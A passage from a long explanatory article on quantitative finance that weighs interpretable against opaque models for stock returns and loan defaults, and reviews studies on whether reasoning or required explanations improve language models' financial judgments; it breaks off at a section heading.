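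To prevent this, a fund can make researchers file a dated hypothesis, including the direction of the expected effect, before they see any results. Macrosynergy's *Modern backtesting with integrity* recommends stating an economic theory up front and limiting the number of attempts. It draws on the protocol in Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz's *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (2018).

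### What a reason adds to a stricter test

The table below adds a stricter test to the example of the fund with 1,000 candidates. Zheng cites research that recommends a t-statistic of at least 3, instead of about 2, for newly claimed return patterns. The figures assume that each real signal has an expected t-statistic of 1.96, which gives it a 50% chance of passing the original test.

| Rule | False signals that pass | Real signals that pass | Share real |
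|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 2, no hypothesis | 49 | 10 | 17% |
| Threshold of 2, prior hypothesis | 9 | 7.5 | 45% |
| Threshold of 3, no hypothesis | 2.6 | 3.0 | 53% |
| Threshold of 3, prior hypothesis | 0.5 | 2.2 | 82% |

On these assumptions, a prior hypothesis is still useful after the correction, because it raises the share of signals that are real from 53% to 82%. Requiring a hypothesis also loses only 2.5 of the ten real signals, while the stricter threshold of 3 loses seven. A weak signal needs many more years of data to reach that threshold, but a researcher can have a good reason for it without more data. This is the best argument for requiring reasons in markets where data are scarce.

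The argument assumes that researchers are good at telling real signals from useless ones, and the record of academic finance is discouraging. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, compared 173 published predictors with signals from a blind search of 29,000 accounting ratios. After the original sample periods ended, the published predictors kept about 52% of their earlier returns and the blindly chosen ones 50%. Published predictors that the original papers explained as a reward for taking risk lost about 71% of their returns, compared with 42% for the others. Only 36 predictors had such an explanation, so the difference is only marginally significant. One of them, based on companies' property holdings, was supported by an elaborate mathematical model but earned one basis point a month over the next 17 years.

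These results count less against hypotheses that researchers write down in advance, since academics may have added many of the published explanations after seeing the data. Chen and colleagues also built 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, a search that any demand for a reason would have ruled out. The portfolios that had done well in the past earned roughly nothing afterwards. Blind search probably works better on accounting ratios because accountants already record things that matter to a business. A reason may therefore be more useful for deciding which data to search than for judging each signal found there. Lueck says much the same in a profile from Aspect Capital, where he argues that people drive the scientific process and that "the art lies in where you focus". AQR similarly requires a rationale for its factors but not for their weights.

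In *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model state an economic mechanism and an expected direction before each test. Of its 280 proposals, 159 passed a conventional test in the predicted direction, far more than chance would produce. Only about six to nine survived the strictest corrections and comparisons with known signals, so the corrections were still necessary even when the model stated a reason first. It is hard to tell how much the reasons helped, because the model revised its ideas after seeing results from the same historical data and had probably learned about many known patterns in training.

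A reason can also point to new evidence. Novy-Marx and Velikov suggest judging an economic story partly by what it predicts beyond the pattern it was written to explain. If falling freight rates hurt the shipping company, they should hurt other shipping companies too, but do less damage to those with long fixed-price contracts. The fund can check this on data it didn't use to find the signal.

Reasons can also help a fund decide when to stop. This may be why Lueck, according to Hedgeweek, thinks understanding matters most when markets are under stress. A signal with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 loses money in about three years out of ten, so one bad year is weak evidence that it has stopped working. But if the fund shorted the shipping company because a large loan was due, and the company then refinances the loan, the fund knows at once that its reason for the trade no longer holds. This helps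 only if the loan was why the model gave the company a low score.

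## Whether readable models predict stock returns and loan defaults less well

McAuliffe thinks a fund loses accuracy when it insists on a model it can read, and Rudin thinks a lender usually doesn't. Both could be right, because McAuliffe predicts prices and much of Rudin's evidence from finance concerns loans. Researchers have compared readable and opaque models on both tasks, and the results differ by task.

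### Share returns

The usual starting point is *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), in which Gu, Kelly and Xiu forecast the monthly returns of nearly 30,000 American shares using data from 1957 to 2016. They combined 94 facts about each company, such as its size and recent return, with eight measures of the state of the economy, and added industry labels, for a total of 920 inputs. They fitted each model on the early decades, refitted it every year, and tested it on the 30 years from 1987.

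The table gives the share of the variation in monthly returns that some of the models explained in the test years. A negative figure means that forecasting a return of zero every month would have been more accurate.

| Model | What it can represent | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all 920 inputs | A straight-line effect for each input | −3.46% |
| Regression on size, value and momentum | Three straight-line effects | 0.16% |
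| Additive model | A curve for each input, but no interactions | 0.19% |
| Boosted trees | Curves and interactions | 0.34% |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | Curves and interactions | 0.40% |

Boosted trees are a sum of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the other.

The three-variable regression is easy to read, and a person could at least inspect each curve in the additive model. The additive model improved the result by only 0.03 percentage points over the regression. Models that also allowed interactions between variables gained another 0.15 to 0.21 points, and Gu and colleagues attribute the advantage of trees and neural networks to these interactions. All their methods relied on much the same inputs, mainly recent returns, liquidity and volatility. The opaque models therefore did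 better by combining ordinary signals, rather than by finding the kind of strange signal that Mercer described.

The neural networks beat the linear models by a statistically significant margin. The trees' advantage over the linear models was marginally significant at best, as was the neural networks' advantage over the trees.

The gaps look bigger when the forecasts are used to pick a portfolio. Each month, Gu and colleagues bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest, giving larger companies more weight. The best neural network had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, compared with 0.61 for the three-variable regression. Over 30 years, each figure has a standard error of about 0.18, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Both figures leave out trading costs. Investors in 1987 didn't have these neural networks, and some of the patterns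 may have lasted only because nobody could find them.

### Twelve thousand parameters and twelve months

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) later went further in favor of complexity, arguing that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. Bryan Kelly also leads machine learning research at AQR, and this is the AQR research that Bloomberg reported as disputed.

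In their most striking example, they forecast the American stock market's return from 15 inputs, such as its dividend yield and its return last month. A computer takes a random weighted sum of the 15, computes its sine and cosine, and repeats this 6,000 times with new random weights, which produces 12,000 features. It then fits a regression on the features using only the past 12 months of returns, forecasts next month's return and invests in proportion to the forecast.

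A regression with 12,000 coefficients can fit 12 returns perfectly in infinitely many ways, and most of them would forecast badly. When the method works, it is because it chooses the fit with the smallest coefficients, usually by minimising the sum of their squares. Suppose the only data come from one month, when two inputs both equalled 1 and the market rose 2%. Any two coefficients that add up to 2 fit that month exactly, including 100 and −98, or 1 and 1. If the inputs next month are 1 and 0.9, the first pair forecasts a rise of 11.8% and the second a rise of 1.9%. Minimising the sum of squares picks 1 and 1.

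This also explains why adding parameters can help. With as many parameters as observations, there is generally only one exact fit, and it may well need huge coefficients whose effects cancel out on past data but not on future data. With many more parameters, there are many exact fits, and the computer can choose one with smaller coefficients. Researchers had already seen large image and language models predict well despite fitting their training data perfectly, so the idea had some precedent.

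Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy made money in the historical data but argues that it learned almost nothing from its 12 months of training. His argument starts from some algebra. When a regression has more features than months, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in those months:

forecast = w₁ × (last month's return) + w₂ × (the return the month before) + … + w₁₂ × (the return 12 months back)

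The weights depend on how similar the inputs were in each past month to the inputs now. With thousands of these random features, the similarity of two months is almost exactly:

similarity = exp(−2 × d²)

Here d is the distance between the two months' inputs. Months at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.61, and months at a distance of 2 have a similarity of 0.0003. (The exact weights also correct for how similar the past months are to one another.)

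The model forecasts returns by averaging what happened after past months, giving more weight to the months that most resemble the present. This would be sensible with a century of data, but within a single year the most similar month is nearly always the latest one, because most of the 15 inputs change slowly. The forecast therefore gives the most weight to recent returns, which makes it a momentum strategy. When the inputs change sharply, every past month looks less similar, so the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions.

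Nagel built a simple rule that does the same thing on purpose:

position = (0.05 / σ²) × [(12/78) × r₁ + (11/78) × r₂ + … + (1/78) × r₁₂]

In this rule, r₁ is last month's return, r₁₂ is the return 12 months back, and σ² is the average variance of the 15 inputs over the year. The rule had an information ratio of 0.39 after adjusting for market exposure, compared with 0.26 for the strategy with 12,000 features. When Nagel controlled for the simple rule's returns, the complex strategy's extra return fell by about two-thirds, and the rest was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

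He then ran two tests of whether the complex strategy had learned anything. First, he altered the returns so that falls tended to follow rises. The regression still produced a momentum strategy, which lost money. Second, he scrambled the inputs to remove most of their predictive content but keep their slow movement and changes in volatility. The strategy earned nearly as much as before.

Kelly and colleagues wrote that their strategy "learns to divest leading up to recessions". According to Nagel, it cut its holdings before recessions because the inputs had become volatile. An investor who believed the strategy had learned to anticipate recessions would have expected it to keep doing so, and might have trusted it with much more money.

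In this case, a one-line rule did at least as well as a model with 12,000 features. But Nagel wrote the rule after working out what the complex model was doing, and someone looking for a readable rule without that knowledge might never have chosen it. It is also unclear whether the rule would work well in the future, since nearly all the gains of both strategies came before the 1970s.

Other critics object that the original paper measured performance separately for each of 1,000 sets of random features and then averaged the results. Nagel cites Jonathan Berk's objection that no investor could have earned the average Sharpe ratio. He also cites Daniel Buncic, who averaged the forecasts first and found that performance no longer improved with complexity. Kelly and Malamud replied in 2025 that an average of many simple models is in effect a complex model. Their reply is fair about what counts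 as complex, but it doesn't answer Nagel, who used so many features that the order of averaging hardly matters.

*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses the same approach, with up to 20,000 random features, to estimate a lower bound on how predictable returns are. It argues that they are more predictable than fitted models show. That would leave room for better models, but a fund can't earn money from predictability that its model has too little data to learn. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) reruns the original experiment with 600 features for 12 months of data, because the benefits of complexity disappear beyond about that point. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) is a theoretical study of what models of this kind can learn.

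Nagel's criticism applies much less to Gu, Kelly and Xiu, who used their models to compare thousands of shares over decades and had hundreds of thousands of observations from the start. Nagel accepts that pooling many shares may let a complex model learn from a shorter period, but warns that even decades of data may be too little for the most complex models.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO invited researchers to build an explainable model of loan default. It supplied about 10,000 applications for home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against their property. Each application came with 23 facts from credit records, and researchers had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Around half did, so this was an unusually risky group.

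FICO's request allowed an opaque model with explanations added afterwards, but Rudin's team built a readable one. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the model. It divides the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Within each group, it assigns points based on the range each input falls into, then converts the points to a probability of default. For instance, an applicant whose "external risk estimate" (a summary score from outside the model) is below 64 gets 1.8 points, while one who scores 81 or more gets −1.1. The model then combines the ten probabilities into a single weighted one. For certain inputs, a worse value, such as more missed payments, can never lower the predicted risk.

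The team compared this model with about 25 others on ten splits of the data. Its area under the ROC curve averaged 0.806. When the other models were given inputs already divided into the same ranges, logistic regression (the standard method behind scorecards) scored 0.801, and the boosted-tree program XGBoost and the best neural network each scored 0.800. The readable model was significantly better than random forests, single trees and some of the neural networks, but the leading models' scores were too close to rank.

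How the inputs were prepared affected the scores more than the choice between these leading models. On the original numbers, logistic regression scored 0.771 and XGBoost 0.782. Dividing the inputs into ranges added 0.030 to the first score and 0.018 to the second, several times the gap between the readable model and its closest rivals.

The improvement for XGBoost is odd, though, because boosted trees choose their own cut-off points, and dividing the inputs into ranges in advance only removes information. The trees were probably fitting noise in the original numbers, and better settings might have helped them too. The result is good evidence that a readable model can match competent opaque ones on this dataset, but weaker evidence that it would match the best possible opaque model.

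Rudin's team won FICO's recognition award, and IBM won first place in a separate empirical evaluation with an even simpler model, according to *AI Explainability 360* (2021). IBM's two rules, with three conditions each, classified 72% of borrowers correctly, compared with about 74% for the best model. In that evaluation, FICO gave data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what the model had predicted, which is much easier with two rules. But two rules only sort applicants into two groups and cannot rank the people within each group, which a lender needs to do if it sets interest rates by risk. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the algorithm behind IBM's entry was right 71% of the time but had an area under the curve of only 0.621.

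### Benchmarks on more loans

One dataset of 10,000 risky borrowers can't show how the models compare across lending in general. In *PaMIR*, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) compared boosted trees with logistic regression on 19 public datasets covering 1.24 million loans, card accounts and companies. When the data were split randomly into training and test sets, boosted trees scored 0.785 on average and logistic regression 0.725. The trees scored higher on 14 of the 19 datasets, and the difference was statistically significant.

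They also ran a more realistic test, in which they scored each application with a model fitted only on loans whose outcomes were already known, since a lender doesn't learn whether a new loan will default until months or years later. The average gap shrank to 0.036, the trees won on only 11 datasets, and the difference was no longer significant.

These averages depend heavily on three datasets from one sample of Polish companies. On one of them, logistic regression scored 0.674 in the random split and boosted trees scored 0.952. Without the three Polish datasets, the average gap is 0.028 in the random split and 0.008 in the realistic test.

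The value of such gaps depends on the lender. Suppose 100,000 people apply to the hypothetical lender, 10% of them would default, and it accepts the 80% with the lowest scores. If its readable model has an area of 0.750 and scores follow a bell curve among both defaulters and non-defaulters, about 5,050 of the accepted borrowers default. An opaque model with an area 0.028 higher would avoid about 430 of those defaults, and one with an area 0.008 higher would avoid about 120. If each default costs $5,000, the lender would save about $2.2 million or $600,000, before subtracting the cost of checking and explaining the opaque model.

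Other readable models can predict better than plain logistic regression. The version in *PaMIR* gives every number a straight-line effect, which the FICO results suggest can by itself lower the area by 0.03. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) describes a borrower's behaviour as a curve over time and feeds that curve into a logistic regression. This significantly raised the area, from 0.890 to 0.900. XGBoost scored 0.894, which was not significantly different from the new model. When the curve used month-end figures instead of daily ones, the area fell to 0.892, so most of the improvement came from more detailed data.

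Better inputs don't always close the gap. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) fitted a scorecard with inputs divided into ranges to Taiwanese credit card data, and it trailed XGBoost by about 0.056. (The scorecard may have been weak, since the plain regression in *PaMIR* did slightly better on a sample of the same data.) The paper then added a boosted-tree correction to the scorecard, and the combined model matched XGBoost (difference 0.001, confidence interval −0.004 to 0.006). But the scorecard supplied at least 90% of the prediction for only 6.3% of borrowers. For the rest, a reader would also have to understand the correction, so the gain in accuracy came largely from making the model less readable.

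A lender can instead keep boosted trees but restrict them so that predicted risk moves only in the sensible direction as certain inputs change. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, found that on large datasets this usually reduced the area under the ROC curve by less than 0.2%, often by an amount indistinguishable from zero. On smaller datasets with many restricted inputs, the reduction was 2–3%. A person still can't read the hundreds of trees, but the lender can promise an applicant that lower debt would not have counted against them.

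Additive models, which add up one curve per input, allow more flexibility while staying readable. A more flexible kind, the GA2M, also includes terms for chosen pairs of inputs, and a person can view each of these terms as a coloured grid. With 23 inputs there are 253 possible pairs, so the model stays readable only if it uses a few of them. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues of seven additive models with five opaque ones on 20 datasets from various fields, which found that readable models do not necessarily predict less well.

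| Comparison | Readable model | Opaque model | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO data, inputs in ranges (Chen and colleagues) | 0.806 | 0.800 (XGBoost) | Probably not |
| Behaviour as a curve (*A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*) | 0.900 | 0.894 (XGBoost) | No |
| 19 datasets, random split (Liashkov and colleagues) | 0.725 | 0.785 (boosted trees) | Yes |
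| 19 datasets, delayed outcomes (Liashkov and colleagues) | 0.717 | 0.753 (boosted trees) | Not shown |

The readable models that matched XGBoost were carefully designed for a particular dataset. The readable models that lost to boosted trees in *PaMIR* were standard ones, and neither they nor the boosted trees had been adjusted. Another standard comparison, *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025), similarly found that combinations of many trees consistently beat both logistic regression and single trees. A lender that wants a readable model without losing accuracy should therefore expect to spend more time building it.

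Opaque models have also improved. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. TabPFN-3, a large neural network trained in advance on a vast number of tables, many of them artificial, performed best. Given a lender's past loans and a new application, it predicts the outcome without further training. Its area averaged 0.764, compared with 0.750 for the best boosted trees, and it came first in 25 of 70 tests.

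TabPFN-3 predicted the overall default rate less well. It underestimated the rate on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The best boosted trees overestimated it by an average of 1.3 points, and logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. A bank with 100,000 loans that relied on TabPFN-3's raw figures would expect about 1,400 too few defaults and might set aside too little money to cover them. Banks can correct this kind of error with a separate adjustment, so they can still use the model if they check its figures.

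### The Rashomon set

In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, their original account of the FICO entry, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) explain that they expected a readable model to do well because most algorithms perform almost equally well when each input is meaningful by itself. Breiman called this situation, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well, the Rashomon effect.

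The Rashomon set is the group of models that come close to the best one:

Rashomon set = all models whose error ≤ (lowest error of any model) + ε

The analyst chooses ε, the largest loss of accuracy that is too small to matter. On the FICO data with inputs grouped into ranges, seven of the models the team tested had an area under the curve within 0.01 of the best. They were two additive models, a logistic regression, XGBoost, two neural networks and a support vector machine (which here separates the two classes with a curved boundary).

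Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains a readable model. Suppose one in 1,000 possible models is in the set. If readable models were a random sample of all models, a collection of 5,000 of them would have about a 99% chance of including at least one member of the set. If only one model in a million were in the set, the chance would be about 0.5%.

But a large Rashomon set only makes a good readable model more likely, because readable models are simple and so aren't a random sample of all models. If defaults depended on hundreds of interactions, every accurate model would need to represent them, and no short scorecard could. The Rashomon set could then be enormous and contain no readable model, so someone still has to search for one.

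A large Rashomon set also makes any single explanation less definitive. One model might put the hypothetical applicant's risk at 18% because of late payments, another at 18% because of card balances, and a third at 14%, low enough to get the loan. If all three are readable, each explanation accurately describes its model, but the reasons given to the applicant, and even the decision, would depend on which model the lender happened to choose.

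### Why lending and trading might differ

The most important difference may be how much an accuracy gap of ε affects profit. In Gu, Kelly and Xiu's study, the neural network explained only 0.24 percentage points more of the variation in returns than the three-variable regression, yet its portfolio had more than twice the Sharpe ratio. A readable model can therefore be nearly as accurate as the best model but much less profitable. A lender usually gains less from a slightly better ranking, as the example of the 100,000 applicants suggests.

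Interactions also seem to matter more for returns than for defaults. On the FICO data, a model that added up points did as well as models that could represent any interaction, whereas the additive model of returns explained little more than half as much as the boosted trees. Most credit inputs move risk in the same direction for nearly every borrower. Another missed payment, for example, raises it. The effect of a recent price rise is less consistent and may depend on a company's size or how heavily its shares are traded. However, Gu and colleagues' additive model allowed no interactions. A GA2M with a few dozen pairwise interactions might close much of the gap, and a fund that wants a readable model should test that first.

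Engineered inputs are a weaker explanation. Credit bureaus have spent decades turning raw records into useful summaries, such as the share of accounts never paid late, and this helps simple models. But the 94 company facts in Gu, Kelly and Xiu's study also came from decades of research, and opaque models still beat readable ones there. Loan data also varies. The Polish company data in *PaMIR*, where the gaps are large, has 64 inputs per company, mostly accounting ratios, and resembles an investor's data more than a credit bureau's.

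Change over time may favour readable models in both fields, because it limits how much past data is still relevant. Traders who find a pattern in returns make it disappear by trading on it. Borrowers have no comparable reason to make a missed payment less informative, but a recession or a new type of loan can change what predicts default. In the realistic test by Liashkov and colleagues, logistic regression was slightly ahead when the models had fewer than 300 known outcomes to learn from, and boosted trees were ahead after that. Their data had no dates, so the test measured the effect of having few outcomes, not of changes in borrowers' behaviour. A lender with a new product and 200 loans with known outcomes therefore has little reason to prefer an opaque model, and a fund that learns from 12 monthly returns has even less.

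## Whether language models make worse financial decisions when they reason first

A fund has two ways to get a language model to reason before it scores a share. It can raise the reasoning effort, which adds hidden reasoning, or it can require an explanation in the reply, such as three sentences on why a shipping company's shares should fall. Only the second gives people reasons they can read. The two may affect performance differently, so finding out whether hidden reasoning helps doesn't establish whether requiring explanations lowers results.

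### Hidden reasoning and 100 American shares

Chen and Wang ran the most careful test of hidden reasoning in trading. They had three inexpensive models (DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) score the same 100 heavily traded American shares on 241 days in 2024, and varied only the reasoning effort. The models returned scores and a few other figures, but no written explanation.

Each request covered 25 stocks. Some requests contained 64 figures for each stock, based on past returns, volatility and trading volume. Others contained up to three news articles for each stock, published between the previous day's market close and 9 a.m. A third set used the same articles with company names and dates removed, because a model might otherwise remember what happened to the company in 2024.

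The model gave each share a score from −1 to 1 and a confidence from 0 to 1, which Chen and Wang combined:

signal = score × (0.5 + 0.5 × confidence)

A score of −0.8 with a confidence of 0.5 becomes a signal of −0.6. Each day the simulated fund bought the ten shares with the highest signals, shorted the ten with the lowest, and held both groups for five trading days.

The table shows the change in the fund's daily return after costs, in basis points, when reasoning effort rose from the lowest setting to "low". The lowest setting was no reasoning for DeepSeek and GPT, and "minimal" for Gemini, whose reasoning can't be reliably switched off. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

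| Model | Price and volume data | News | Masked news |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +6.2 (−7.2 to 19.6) | +0.4 (−9.0 to 9.8) | +1.4 (−6.8 to 9.7) |
| GPT | +3.5 (−2.5 to 9.6) | −0.6 (−5.9 to 4.7) | 0.0 (−4.3 to 4.4) |
| Gemini | +0.8 (−6.2 to 7.7) | −0.1 (−8.1 to 7.8) | −1.1 (−8.4 to 6.2) |

Every interval includes zero, so none of the nine tests shows a reliable gain or loss. Chen and Wang also tried portfolios of 5, 15 and 20 shares on each side. Of the 36 combinations of model, information and portfolio size, one showed an apparently reliable gain, which is about what chance alone would produce.

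GPT reasoned far less than DeepSeek. Going by Chen and Wang's token counts, GPT generated about 90 tokens of hidden reasoning per request at the low setting, or fewer than four per share. DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 per request across its low, high and maximum settings. GPT's results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of long reasoning.

Reasoning also affected how well the models followed instructions, though not in a consistent direction. On the unmasked news, it cut Gemini's invalid replies from 54 to 14 out of 964. On price and volume data, it raised GPT's from 4 to 14. Each invalid reply leaves a fund without scores for 25 shares, but the improvement for Gemini didn't lead to better returns.

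### Why a year of trading couldn't settle the question

Chen and Wang decided in advance that a gain of 0.25 basis points a day, or about 0.6% a year, would be worth having. Their tests had almost no chance of detecting one that small. The smallest true effect that a test will detect four times out of five is:

detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 is the extra margin a true effect needs to clear it 80% of the time. The most precise of the nine tests, GPT on masked news, had a standard error of 2.2 basis points a day, which gives a detectable effect of 6.2 basis points. The least precise, DeepSeek on price and volume data, had a detectable effect of 19.2 basis points. Over 252 trading days, these effects add up to about 16% and 48% of the fund's capital.

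If reasoning had cost the fund 10% a year, or earned it an extra 10%, each of these tests would probably have missed it. To detect a gain of 0.25 basis points a day, even the most precise test would need a standard error about 25 times smaller, which would take about 25 × 25, or roughly 600, years of trading. So although the tests found no reliable gain, it is still unknown whether reasoning raises or lowers returns.

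The models also had little skill at predicting returns, so reasoning had little to improve. Of the 18 portfolios (nine comparisons, with two settings each), 13 lost money after costs, and the best earned 2.2% a year. If a model can't predict returns, thinking for longer about the same data may only produce a different random portfolio. Reasoning might help or hurt a model with some skill, and this experiment can't show which.

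The results also changed during the year. With price and volume data, low reasoning reduced DeepSeek's return by 10 basis points a day in the first half of 2024 and raised it by 21 in the second. Seven of the nine estimates change sign if at least one quarter is left out.

Some of the noise came from the models themselves. Chen and Wang chose 48 of the dates without looking at the returns and ran every request for those dates three times. On masked news, low reasoning raised GPT's return by 5.8 basis points a day in one run and lowered it by 6.7 and 2.4 in the other two, so a fund that ran the comparison once might have adopted or abandoned reasoning by chance.

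Two runs of GPT or Gemini at the same setting never picked exactly the same 20 shares on any of these dates. More reasoning made Gemini less consistent. On masked news, the overlap between two runs fell from 46% to 36% of all the shares either run picked. GPT's consistency changed little, perhaps because it hardly reasoned.

### The loss on masked news

The repeated runs also produced Chen and Wang's one clear result. On masked news, DeepSeek earned 9.0 basis points a day less with low reasoning than with none (95% interval 1.8 to 16.2), and it did worse in all three runs. Over a year of 252 trading days, the difference adds up to about 23% of capital (95% interval 4.5% to 41%).

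The test covers only 68 days of returns, during which the actual shortfall was about 6%, so a fund shouldn't expect to lose 23% a year. The result held across three runs, so it didn't depend on the randomness in DeepSeek's replies, but all three runs used the same 68 days of market data. In the full-year test, the same change in reasoning gave a gain of 1.4 basis points a day.

This was also one of nine comparisons between low and lowest effort on the repeated dates. If reasoning had no effect and the nine tests were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of at least one gap this significant. The loss gives a fund reason to check its own model, but it is weak evidence that reasoning generally makes financial decisions worse.

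Raising DeepSeek's reasoning effort further didn't reliably reverse the drop in returns. At maximum effort, it earned less per day than it did without reasoning: 8.2 basis points less on masked news, 4.1 less on ordinary news and 4.9 less on price and volume data. None of these differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. Chen and Wang point out that their experiment can't show why reasoning would lower returns.

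The researchers recommend leaving reasoning at the lowest setting until a fund's own tests show a repeatable gain. This is a sensible default, but it saves little money. All 32,352 requests in the experiment cost $415, so a large fund could afford to keep testing.

### Comparisons between different models

*When Reasoning Fails* (Sodha, 2025) found a much bigger apparent penalty for reasoning. It compared GPT-4o mini, which answers directly, with GPT-5, which had 512 tokens for hidden reasoning. Both models forecast next-day returns for between 5 and 36 Indian shares, and neither gave an explanation. After costs, and with the same statistical adjustments to both sets of forecasts, the direct model had a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 and the reasoning model had one of −5.7.

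The two models differ in size, training and age as well as in reasoning, so the gap could come from any of these. The 512-token limit applied to the whole list, so GPT-5 had about 100 tokens per share with five shares and about 14 with 36. Its rankings got worse as the list grew, but this may only be because it ran out of tokens. Sodha concludes that the limit should grow with the number of shares.

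The Sharpe ratios are hard to believe. A worthless forecast should earn about nothing before costs, so trading too often probably accounts for much of the −5.7. The best method, ridge regression, is a readable linear model that keeps its coefficients small. Its Sharpe ratio was 4.2, which would put a fund among the best in the world.

In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) tested 21 models on current prices and news instead of historical data. For 50 trading days from August 2025, each model divided a simulated portfolio among 15 American shares and cash. Yu, Li and You concluded that models built for reasoning had no advantage. The "thinking" version of Alibaba's Qwen3 gained 1.8%, while the ordinary version of the same size gained 3.5%. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, gained 2.1%.

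But OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gained 6.0% and came second out of 21, and GPT-5, which Sodha chose as a reasoning model, came third with 5.3%. The two versions of Qwen3 are the fairest comparison, but that is only one pair of models over ten weeks. All 21 models also had to write out their thoughts before choosing a portfolio, so the test doesn't measure how any of them would have done without writing them out.

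The models also traded on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events such as a ceasefire or a change in interest rates. o3 lost 55% there. The models' results in the two markets were almost uncorrelated. Yu and colleagues infer that each market needs its own strategy, but luck would produce the same pattern.

### Reasoning when prices are moving

Hidden reasoning takes time, and none of the tests so far penalized models for it. Cheng, Granger and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Not Algorithms*, varied the amount of reasoning and the speed of the market in a real-time simulator. The models had to choose which tenders (offers to trade a block of shares on set terms) to accept, then trade out of the resulting positions.

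More reasoning improved the models' choice of tenders, but they also tried to accept expired tenders and were left with shares they hadn't sold. Whether reasoning helped depended on how fast the market moved. The models became competitive with a conventional trading program only when they judged the tenders and ordinary code did the calculations and the selling.

A fund that scores 100 shares once each morning has time for a few minutes of reasoning, but a fund that predicts prices 15 minutes ahead, as Voleon does, could lose much of a forecast's value in that time.

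### Demanding an explanation of financial news

In *Reasoning or Overthinking*, Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025) directly tested the effect of requiring explanations. The two BlackRock researchers had three OpenAI models label 4,845 sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Five to eight people with financial knowledge had already labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct.

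Each model answered four types of prompt. One asked only for the label, one for a short explanation and then the label, one for a long explanation and then the label, and one for the label and then an explanation. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 reason only in the text of their replies. The third model, o3-mini, always does some hidden reasoning before it replies, even when the prompt asks only for the label.

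The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the three labels, for the 2,262 sentences that the human readers all agreed on and the 627 they disagreed on most.

| Model and sentences | Label only | Label, then explanation | Short explanation first | Long explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unanimous | 0.895 | 0.865 | 0.841 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4o, disputed | 0.561 | 0.560 | 0.548 | 0.505 |
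| GPT-4.1, unanimous | 0.890 | 0.830 | 0.776 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4.1, disputed | 0.552 | 0.537 | 0.504 | 0.534 |
| o3-mini, unanimous | 0.797 | 0.825 | 0.776 | 0.784 |
| o3-mini, disputed | 0.504 | 0.542 | 0.482 | 0.506 |

Explaining first lowered the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in every row. Going by the paper's tables of errors, a short explanation reduced F1 across all 4,845 sentences from 0.78 to 0.74 for GPT-4o, from 0.77 to 0.68 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.70 to 0.68 for o3-mini. GPT-4.1 gave about 450 more wrong labels, far more than chance would produce. Explaining first didn't help with longer and more complicated sentences either.

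The whole increase in GPT-4.1's errors came from neutral sentences. When it explained first, it classified many sentences as good or bad news that the human readers considered neutral. In an example from Vamvourellis and Mehta, o3-mini inferred from a sentence about a company's presence in a few American towns that the business must be growing.

### Why the score fell even when the label came first

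GPT-4.1's score on the unanimous sentences fell from 0.890 to 0.830 when it wrote an explanation after the label, and to 0.776 when it wrote a short explanation first. So a little over half of the total fall appeared when the explanation came too late to influence the label. The same is true of GPT-4o.

The prompt itself must have caused that part of the fall, through either the instruction to explain or other differences in wording. A model told to justify its label may choose "neutral" less often because that label leaves little to write about. This fits GPT-4.1's errors, since it labelled neutral sentences as positive more often under this prompt too, but Vamvourellis and Mehta didn't test the idea.

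o3-mini scored best when the prompt asked for the label first. However, its hidden reasoning still came before the label, and changing the prompt may have altered that reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model performs when it answers without reasoning.

Vamvourellis and Mehta also found that F1 was lower when the models wrote more. When GPT-4.1 was prompted to give a long explanation before its answer, it scored 0.820 on the fifth of sentences where its replies were shortest and 0.490 on the fifth where they were longest. They interpret this as overthinking and relate it to psychologists' distinction between fast and slow thought. But models probably write more about difficult sentences, which they would get wrong more often anyway. The comparison between prompts is better evidence because every prompt was tested on the same sentences.

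### Agreeing with people and making money

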